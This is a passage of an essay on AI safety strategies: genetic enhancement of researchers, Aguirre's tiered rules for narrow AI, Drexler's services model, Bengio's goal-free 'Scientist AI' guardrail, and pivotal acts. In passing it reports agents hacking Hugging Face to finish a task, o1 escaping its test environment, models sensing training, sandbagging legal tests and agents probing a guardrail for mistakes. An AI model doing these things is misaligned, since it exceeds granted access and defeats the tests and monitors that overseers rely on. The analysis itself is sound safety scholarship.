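The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it would take 15 to 30 years to make genetic enhancement usable on a large scale. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve anything. He expects the whole process to take at least 40 to 50 years.

Part of this estimate reflects the size of the programme he has in mind. At about $100,000 a child, $1 trillion would pay for 10 million enhanced people a year, so he assumes the programme would need artificial wombs. A programme that aimed for only a few thousand future researchers could do without them.

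In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. The first enhanced adults would then appear after 25 to 30 years. Current funding is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, planned to give $2–4 million for human enhancement work in 2026.

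Safety testing could take longer than the scientific research. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers expected that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood before anyone attempted larger changes, which would add about 20 years. According to Undark, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimate that just understanding the risks of heritable editing would take much more than a decade.

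Many people think AGI will arrive long before then. Benson-Tilsen replies that a late solution can still be worth hurrying. By AGI he means a system likely to take over the world soon after someone builds it. If there is a chance h each year that someone does, then saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the total risk by

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

The first term is the chance of reaching year 40 safely, calculated with the same formula as the odds of a halt lasting. The table uses his example values of h, 5% and 10%, and adds two lower ones.

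| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Benefit of being ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |

Reducing the risk of extinction by five percentage points would be an enormous achievement, but the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one-in-three chance, the benefit at a 5% yearly chance of AGI would fall to 1.7 points. The benefit also falls quickly as AGI gets closer. At a yearly chance of 20%, which no longer looks extreme given how much AI research is already automated, it is about a hundredth of a point.

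Part of the argument still holds if the yearly danger is uncertain. Someone who is 80% sure that it is 20%, but thinks it could instead be 2%, should still expect a benefit of about 1.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 2% case. Benson-Tilsen puts a pause first and sees enhancement as a way to use the time. The table supports that order, since speeding up the biology by ten years helps most when the yearly danger is around 2%, and only a halt is likely to bring it that low soon.

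### Whether smarter people would reduce the danger

Like Leahy, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that building a beneficial AI takes more ideas than building a lethal one. Greater human intelligence should therefore help more with building the beneficial one.

He also asks whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. He thinks it wouldn't, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so he concludes that more would probably help. His first claim is doubtful, because the world would surely take longer to build superintelligence without its most gifted researchers.

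In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways enhancement could do harm, though he doesn't believe all of them. Gifted people often enjoy technical puzzles, and AI companies would offer them a lot of money. Some would work on the theory of intelligence, which needs few chips. Regulators would gain less, because persuading politicians and the public to restrict AI depends more on time and patient explanation than on brilliant ideas. Companies might also rush to finish superintelligence before the enhanced children grew up.

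Alignment might benefit less than other AI research even if equally able people worked on both. Benson-Tilsen points out that capability researchers can run many experiments side by side and see what works. Alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they can find the next, and the most important problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to build. Suppose alignment still needs A years of work at today's pace, and a dangerous AI needs C years. If enhancement makes alignment research a times faster and capability research c times faster, alignment comes first only when

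a ÷ c > A ÷ C

If solving alignment would take five times as long as building dangerous AI at today's pace, enhancement has to speed up alignment research more than five times as much as capabilities research for alignment to be solved first. Speeding up both equally would make the disaster happen sooner. A halt helps by slowing capabilities research directly, but inspectors would find enhanced theorists' work the hardest to detect.

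Benson-Tilsen answers that if society keeps steering its brightest people into dangerous research, it has a deep problem that may take more intelligence to solve. He also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger sooner, and others to find warnings harder to dismiss when they come from people who are obviously more able.

The evidence so far is discouraging. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that millions of people have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on AI risk, even though the subject is now well known. The commenter concluded that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen accepted that the question matters and said it increases the importance of other traits and of the culture in which enhanced children grow up. In his own list, he compares people who become smarter but not wiser to a three-year-old with an adult's strength.

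### Whether enhanced people would be harder to align than AI

Millidge objects that enhancement replaces one alignment problem with a worse one. Humans want power and status, and the clever ones can already plot and deceive. He asks what anyone would do if a tenth of the enhanced humans turned out to be brilliant psychopaths planning to take over. Engineers can inspect an AI's internal workings, control what it learns from, copy it, test the copies, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong, but they can't do any of this to a person. Each enhanced child would also be different, and an experiment to see how a set of genes affects character would take 20 years. He sees no hope of aligning enhanced humans if people can't align a machine, which is easier to study and control.

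Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. They add that some very intelligent people are very altruistic, and that people have at least some ability to recognise who is kind. Millidge replies that values come largely from culture, which language models learn from text. He also argues that human values have changed so much over history that nobody knows how they would develop in far more capable people.

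He is right that parents have much less control over a child than engineers have over an AI. But tools for inspecting and correcting a system help only if the engineers know what to look for, and the pessimists doubt that they do. An enhanced person also can't run a million copies of themselves or rewrite their own mind overnight, and would grow up among billions of other people who could resist them. A few thousand enhanced researchers would therefore be far less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence.

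Millidge's argument is much stronger against his own scenario of 10 million enhanced people a year, in which ordinary people would soon depend on them for science, wealth and government. A small programme would avoid that dependence, but Benson-Tilsen wants a large one. Wisdom and sanity are probably harder to select for than IQ, so he hopes that if many people are enhanced, some will have those qualities by chance. He also thinks it would be wrong to restrict the technology to a few people.

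### Objections to enhancing children

A child can't consent to genetic enhancement, and its descendants would inherit any mistake. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. That might make a good life more likely, but it would not help a child harmed by an error in the method. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In the United States, a clause Congress adds to spending bills each year effectively forbids pregnancies with edited embryos, though Undark reports that start-ups have considered working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates.

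A second objection comes from the history of eugenics, in which governments decided which people were fit to have children. Critics in the discussion of the *FAQ* saw the same pattern of inflated promises and appeals to prejudice. Benson-Tilsen says he wants parents to be free to choose instead, with nobody entitled to tell them which traits are good. A commenter on *New cause area* replied that the technology's inventors would not control how societies used it, and that people have often committed atrocities against groups they thought genetically inferior. Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a separate group. This seems plausible for gains of ten or twenty points, but much less so for people seven standard deviations above average.

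Parents may not feel free to refuse embryo screening, either. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Inequality would add to the pressure. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Benson-Tilsen proposes making the technology cheap, improving genetic scores for people of every ancestry, and using independent auditors to stop clinics from pressuring parents into particular choices. Cheap access would reduce inequality, but it could increase the pressure to use the technology, since parents could no longer give cost as a reason to decline.

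Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that a decision affecting the whole species can't be left to individual customers. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that 45% of the public supports using genetic selection to prevent disease and 30% supports using it to raise intelligence. Pessimists who want to use enhancement during a halt would therefore have to win the political argument for enhancement while the argument over the halt continued in many of the same countries.

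There is also something troubling about having children in order to save the world. Benson-Tilsen wants to keep his own motive separate from how anyone uses the technology, so that nobody uses the danger from AI to pressure people into having certain children. By the same principle, those children would be free to ignore AI or to build it.

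## Building narrow systems in place of general ones

Enhanced researchers would take decades to arrive, and meanwhile people would want better AI for medicine, transport and science. Narrow AI, which developers build for a single domain, might provide much of this without bringing superintelligence closer. Anthony Aguirre, the president of FLI, has written a detailed proposal for regulation based on this hope.

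### Three properties and five tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers of AI come from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has high generality if it works across many subjects, including ones its developers never trained it for. It has high intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AGI would have all three properties. Aguirre would let developers build systems with one or two, including general systems that answer questions but take no actions, with stricter rules for systems that combine more of the properties.

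| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
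| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden on the same terms |

So Aguirre doesn't ban AGI outright. The guarantee he requires is a number for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it, which other safety-critical industries already have to provide. Nobody can provide one for AGI, so in practice his rule halts AGI development until the science improves. He hopes AI will eventually help prove mathematically that people can always switch a given system off, but such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties.

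The top tier depends on computing power alone. Its cap on training compute is a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and was higher than any training run had used when Aguirre wrote. Its cap on running speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test. A competent person could solve each puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. The speed cap would therefore hold a system like o3 to about human speed, though a more efficient model could be much faster.

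Better methods would also weaken the training cap, as they would weaken any limit on FLOP. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps, and accepts that the caps might still allow some dangerous systems.

Because regulation takes years to write, Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Companies that build or run a system with all three properties would face strict liability, and would pay for any harm it did even if nobody could show they had been careless. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computation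 allowed under the cap.

Strict liability would give companies a good reason to sell narrower products, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. If victims could prove it in one case out of five, a company that expects its system to do $1 billion of damage would expect to pay $200 million under ordinary liability rules and $1 billion under strict liability. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and no one could sue after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that preventing large-scale disasters ultimately requires regulation.

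### An older plan for many small services

Before large language models became popular, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed meeting people's needs with many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He started instead from how researchers produce AI. They choose a problem, define an objective, and use an optimisation method to get a system that performs the task. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service stops once it has translated the document.

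With enough services, including some that develop new services, people could automate nearly any task without building one system that did everything. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 Effective Altruism talk, he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI. He expected people to build agents too, as useful products among many others.

General models have weakened Drexler's proposal more as a forecast than as a design. Developers got breadth from single models without first assembling many specialised ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and Aguirre notes that it picked up many abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended, because predicting text well requires so many skills. A company that needs translations, legal summaries and computer code can now rent one model for all three. But developers often combine a model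 with search tools, other models, and copies that check its work, and the result looks much like a collection of services. Aguirre cites Drexler's design as a way to build powerful systems from parts that people can monitor.

The break-ins of 2026 exposed a weakness in relying on bounds. OpenAI's agents had a limited assignment with an end point, but they hacked Hugging Face to complete it, and nothing effectively limited the resources they could seize on the way. A service's safety depends on how well its limits are enforced, and a general model can find many more ways around them than a translation program can.

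### A protein model and a driverless car

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The 2020 version came close to laboratory accuracy for many proteins, and DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million. Aguirre says AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, which would be around 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation within a day, and it is well below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require permission.

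AlphaFold didn't need a general model, but its designers used ideas from research on other kinds of AI. One was attention, a technique for finding which parts of an input are relevant to each other. Google researchers had made it the basis of the transformer in 2017 while working on machine translation. For AlphaFold 3, in 2024, the designers also borrowed diffusion, a method developed largely for generating images. A ban on research into better general-purpose AI would therefore probably slow narrow AI too, although scientists could keep using existing methods.

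AlphaFold's designers also had roughly 170,000 protein structures to train it on, which scientists had determined by experiment and shared over half a century. Few fields have comparable data, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat.

Driving is harder to keep narrow. Waymo's cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so they are highly autonomous, but they can only drive. Aguirre notes that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that making them safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver may have to interpret a police officer's gesture, or guess that a child will follow a ball into the road. General models have a lot of this knowledge, and in 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini. So a product may do only one job even though its developers needed a general model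 to make it.

### How a law would tell narrow from general

Under Aguirre's rules for counting training compute, a model's total includes the FLOP used to train any model it was adapted from or whose outputs it learned from. A small driving system based on Gemini would therefore count as a very large model, and its makers would have to prove that it was narrow. Without this rule, a developer could distil a dangerous general model into a small one and report only the small one's FLOP.

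Compute limits can also misclassify systems with a simpler history. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's official summary defines the "advanced AI" it would pause as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. GPT-4 exceeds that threshold, at about 2 × 10^25, though Aguirre rates it as neither autonomous nor expert. A model that helped someone design a virus could be thousands of times smaller than GPT-4 and much more dangerous.

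A law that tests what a system can do comes closer to serving its purpose, but it then has to define human performance. In the first summary that Sanders and Casar published, AI could meet this part of the definition by matching people. Stan reports that under the bill they introduced about three weeks later, it has to beat people in most domains or tasks.

But whether a system wins at "most" tasks depends on which tasks are listed. Suppose a model beats people at 90% of tasks in mathematics and programming, and at 10% of tasks that involve managing people or learning on the job. If the list has equal numbers of each, the model wins at half of them and is legal. If three-quarters of the list is mathematics and programming, it wins at 70%, and its makers could go to prison. Lawmakers would also have to specify which people to compare it with, since Aguirre points out that people differ too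 much at any task for there to be one human level. Marcus calls the bill naive about the complexities of benchmarking, and worries that authoritarians could exploit its rules. A developer who knew the test could also train a model to do badly on it so that the model stayed legal.

The bill's list of precursor traits avoids this counting because a single trait is enough, but it covers much more. Roll Call's examples include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. Reason adds that the bill would ban possessing or funding such a system as well as developing it, and that criminal penalties would apply to recklessness as well as intent. The sponsors' own claims about today's models support the objection that the bill covers existing AI. Casar says it wouldn't pause all AI, but the deception trait, read literally, might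 cover even a program that only plays poker, because it bluffs its opponents. Its makers would have to persuade a court that bluffing at cards could not "lead to" superintelligence.

Aguirre's tiers also have the odd result that MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, faces stricter rules than GPT-4. He lists MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, and GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1.

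A bigger problem is that AI has advanced since Aguirre wrote. Today's best agents handle many subjects, work alone for long periods and match experts at many tasks, so they would probably belong in RT-3, whose requirements nobody can meet. Axios notes that OpenAI released Astra, the model its president thought might qualify as AGI, on the day Sanders announced his bill. Aguirre's scheme is therefore open to the same criticism as the bill, that rules written to stop AGI in advance might now forbid products already on sale.

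In September 2026 Aguirre suggested different wording, which Marcus quotes with approval. Under his version, developers could keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. To go further, they would have to convince a capable independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. This is an improvement, because comparing two AI systems is easier than comparing an AI system with humanity, and because the developer has to prove its case when the answer is unclear. But the law would need to fix the frontier at a particular date, or the limit would rise with every new model.

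### What customers would go without

Aguirre thinks people may lose surprisingly little by giving up AGI. He argues that engineers could devise a way to score performance on nearly any well-defined task, then train a narrow system to do the task better than a person. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Because large models are expensive to run, companies already distil them into smaller, more specialised ones.

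Much paid work is less well defined than this, and somebody has to decide which task comes next. If narrow tools make a share s of a job k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If the tools do 80% of a scientist's work ten times faster, the scientist gets through about 3.6 times as much work. Even infinitely fast tools would only raise this to 5 times, because the other 20% would take as long as before. A general agent might do that part as well.

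A 3.6-fold gain would be enormous for science or medicine, but according to Aguirre, the leading companies are after a large fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output, which they would capture by replacing workers. Narrow AI can be a good business, but it is a poor substitute for that, so these companies are unlikely to settle for it unless the law requires it.

A compromise would be to spend half of a capped training budget on general knowledge and the rest on a few specialities. Aguirre expects this to give superhuman skill in those areas, backed by near-human general intelligence. Such a system might suit driving very well, but it is no longer really narrow, and he warns that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

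### Narrow systems that are dangerous anyway

A narrow system is unlikely to take over the world, but people can misuse it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules, so that it sought them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Making a chemical weapon is much harder than designing one, but the model needed neither autonomy nor general knowledge to produce these designs. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants strong restrictions on which systems developers may publish, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a published model.

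Narrow AI for AI research could undermine a halt more directly. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, also from 2022, only searches for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, and this multiplication is most of the work of running a neural network. It found methods that were 10–20% faster on particular chips, a small gain compared with training methods that improve threefold a year. But a set of such tools, each for a different part of chip design or training, could do much of the research that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Drexler's plan explicitly includes services that develop AI, and a government that adopted the plan during a halt would have to leave out those services.

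## General systems without goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI with the broad knowledge that narrow systems lack, but without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent, but it could only output probabilities and would not favour one outcome over another, just as a weather model forecasts rain without favouring it.

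### Oracles and tools

Philosophers had already discussed oracles, meaning superintelligent systems that people confine and allow only to answer questions. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists problems that Bostrom saw with them in 2014. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. People could also misuse an oracle that was itself safe.

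Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action.

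Much of the work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence once it had been built. Bengio's group instead wants to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

### Explanations first, then probabilities

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and gives each a weight using Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

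Here length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The probability of answer Y to question X is

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum.

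Most training text consists of things people said, many of them false. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio explained that developers would label such text as a record that somebody made a claim, and would label proofs, measurements and other verified facts differently. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it. One possible explanation is that the Earth is flat, so the system has to estimate how likely that is. Users could then ask for that estimate, whereas an ordinary language model tells them what a person might say about the Earth.

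### Blocking an agent's action

Bengio's group would first use the system as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. The guardrail estimates the chance that an action would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

Suppose an agent that runs a hospital's computers proposes to delete a folder. Theory A is that the folder holds old backups. Theory B, that it holds live patient records, takes three more bits to state, so A starts out eight times as likely. But the log shows that someone opened the folder last week, which has a 10% chance under A and a 40% chance under B. The weights become 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, or two-thirds for A and one-third for B. If deleting the folder has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming a patient under A and a 30% chance under B, then

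P(harm) = ⅔ × 0.001 + ⅓ × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have reported a 0.1% risk and allowed it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system did nothing. If leaving the folder alone carries a 0.1% risk, deleting it multiplies the odds of harm by about 110. This version of the rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, which would be wrong for a machine that keeps a patient breathing.

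The rule also applies to each action separately. An action that raises the odds of harm by 5% might pass, but a hundred such actions could raise them about 130-fold. The designers would need a risk budget for the whole series, and they have left the details to future work.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero planned to start by adapting an existing language model into a guardrail. It would later train a Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation.

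LawZero's main result by late 2026 was the mathematical safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. Its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), called the result a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. The safety case sets out what the labelling of training text must achieve, but it gives no finished method for it and leaves experimental tests for later.

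In late November, LawZero's research page also described experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals during one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use such signals to work out that it is in training. The result is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work, and the page listed no measurements of one.

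### Whether goals could appear anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers can choose to build a docile tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book, they argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Gwern similarly expects a very intelligent tool to contain search and planning processes of its own, which might find that gaining power helps with almost any task.

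Bengio responds that the danger comes from rewarding results. Developers would train the Scientist AI only to explain a fixed set of data, and would never adjust it based on what happened after people used its answers. If a false answer gained it influence, training would penalize the error without rewarding the influence.

In 2025 his group added that a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write, so Bayes' rule penalises it. But this penalty applies to theories about the world, and a goal could also sit in the neural network that approximates them. The safety case deals with that possibility through a bound:

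P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all the untrained predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply a group's share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes.

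This number is only an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. If one flaw in the network caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1%. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Experiments could show that R is too large, but experiments alone could not show that it is small enough.

Removing rewards for results would still be an improvement, because those rewards are the best-understood source of unintended goals. Researchers still disagree about whether a network can predict expert planners in every field without doing some planning towards goals of its own, and the proof assumes much of the answer.

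### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Even a predictor with no goals can affect what it predicts. If it announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it announces 5%, they may stay calm. A forecast q is accurate when

q = P(bank fails | someone publishes q)

Both 5% and 90% could satisfy this equation, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, includes another example, in which a medical AI's terrifying diagnosis drives the patient to a painful death and so proves correct. One participant replied that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it.

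Bengio's group suggested in 2025 that users ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effects of each possible announcement, and an ordinary program chooses one using written rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the problem of several accurate answers from the predictor to the program. That is an improvement because auditors can read and check the rules, but whoever writes them gains some power over banks and elections.

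### Probabilities in unfamiliar cases

A guardrail relies on its probabilities, which should at least be consistent, so that asking about harm directly gives the same result as averaging over the theories. If the network in the hospital example answered 0.5% when asked directly, although its own theories implied 10%, whether the agent deleted the folder could depend on how someone phrased the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) sets out a test of whether leading language models have this consistency. It cites earlier work in which models broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 100%. The Scientist AI's training would penalise such errors.

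Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, every plausible theory may predict that an action is safe. The safety case does not rule out such errors, because it measures danger by what the data support rather than by what is true. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that this fails to address their main worry, since nobody has data from a world in which an AI could take over.

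Bengio proposes that the system estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject questions when its confidence is too low. That would catch many mistakes, but the confidence estimates may also be wrong in unfamiliar cases. Rejecting questions would also make the guardrail least useful for original research, where much of the work is unfamiliar.

An agent may also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approved one in 10,000 harmful actions at random, an agent that proposed 50,000 harmful actions would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

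This requirement is expensive. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, a run as large as the biggest known in 2025 would cost about $500 million, more than twelve times LawZero's starting funds. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, says critics worry that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the system is close to current designs, can reuse their methods, and will not take a decade.

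### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern expects people to prefer agents even if tools are safer, because people want to be at their destination rather than just have good directions. Human approval also slows everything down, which matters more as the AI gets faster. People may add mistakes too. By about 2007, teams of humans and programs playing chess increasingly lost because of the human's errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

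He also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool.

Bengio's group answers that a system can learn actively without having goals. The Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people could run them. Ordinary software could search databases on its behalf, under rules that auditors can check. This is a good reply to the claim about intelligence, and the fact that today's language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text also supports it. But the reply does little to answer the claim about what customers want.

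In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepted that there is demand for agents and said LawZero's next step after the guardrail would be to build one. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose accordingly. This is the version most likely to succeed commercially, but it has the least evidence of safety because the published safety case does not cover it. Bengio believes similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe.

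Someone else could build an agent the same way and leave out the safety goal. It would take only a short program:

1. Ask the predictor which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the next question, and start again.

The whole system has a goal, even though the predictor has none at any point in this loop. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI might even recommend being turned into an agent. If asked for the best plan, it would look for the most effective use of its owner's resources, and the most effective resource might be the AI itself.

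### Which pessimists would use it

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him. He sees the Scientist AI partly as a way for researchers to find out whether safe superintelligence is possible, with less reason to fear sabotage than if they relied on an agent. Others worried about extinction have funded the work. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* names FLI and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among LawZero's early donors. Aguirre's proposed tiers also leave room for such systems.

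Yudkowsky and Soares reject the tool route because engineers would need to control what training puts inside the system, the same skill they lack for alignment. The Scientist AI has an easier target because its makers needn't give it good values, but they must still define the harm it should prevent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition strong enough to withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve alignment. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough, because the predictor would not be looking for loopholes. That hope is weaker when the predictor serves as a guardrail on an agent that might look for them.

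A working Scientist AI would also not stop agents that other people run without a guardrail. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio writes that agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a person did them. His 2025 paper calls for laws and international treaties as well as technical safeguards, and in September 2026 he said the world needed controls like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*).

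Better predictors could make other people's agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that once somebody built dangerous agents, skilled planning tools would accelerate them. It doubts that a ban on agents would hold and suggests developing agents sooner, before the tools become too good. That would bring forward the danger that pessimists want to delay. A ban would have to cover the short programs that turn predictors into agents, and governments would have to protect the strongest predictors from theft. Leahy wants a ban before any safe project begins for a similar reason.

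The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would probably also restrict work on the Scientist AI. A predictor as capable as today's best agents would probably need far more than the 10^24 FLOP their agreement allows, so LawZero would need an exemption. Without a halt, LawZero would have to keep pace with companies that have far more money.

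## Using one powerful AI to stop all others

A narrow or goal-free AI could be perfectly safe without stopping a careless developer elsewhere from building a dangerous one. Some alignment pessimists therefore hoped that a careful group would build a powerful AI first and use it for one limited task that would prevent anyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence. They call such a task a pivotal act. The group would only need to align its AI well enough for that task, which might be much easier than aligning a superintelligence that runs the world.

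### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, on the alignment website Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. In practice, researchers use it for events that secure a good outcome from AI or greatly improve the odds of one. The definition is deliberately strict. Under a looser one, someone seeking a grant could call a paper about lorry drivers pivotal by arguing that driverless lorries cause unemployment, unemployment makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI.

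Yudkowsky compares AI progress to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces. A red ace is a safe superintelligence, a black ace is an unsafe one, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. An AI that plays chess or trades shares is one of the other cards. A pivotal act either stops the dealing or greatly changes the share of aces that are red, for example from 10% to 90%. Raising the share from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but it would be too small a change to count as a pivotal act.

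A pivotal act doesn't have to destroy anything. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of alignment research takes less than four days. Making some people much smarter than anyone alive also qualifies. A world government that monitors dangerous technology is a borderline case. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics doesn't count, because neither would stop other developers from building an unsafe superintelligence.

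### Why the task has to be large

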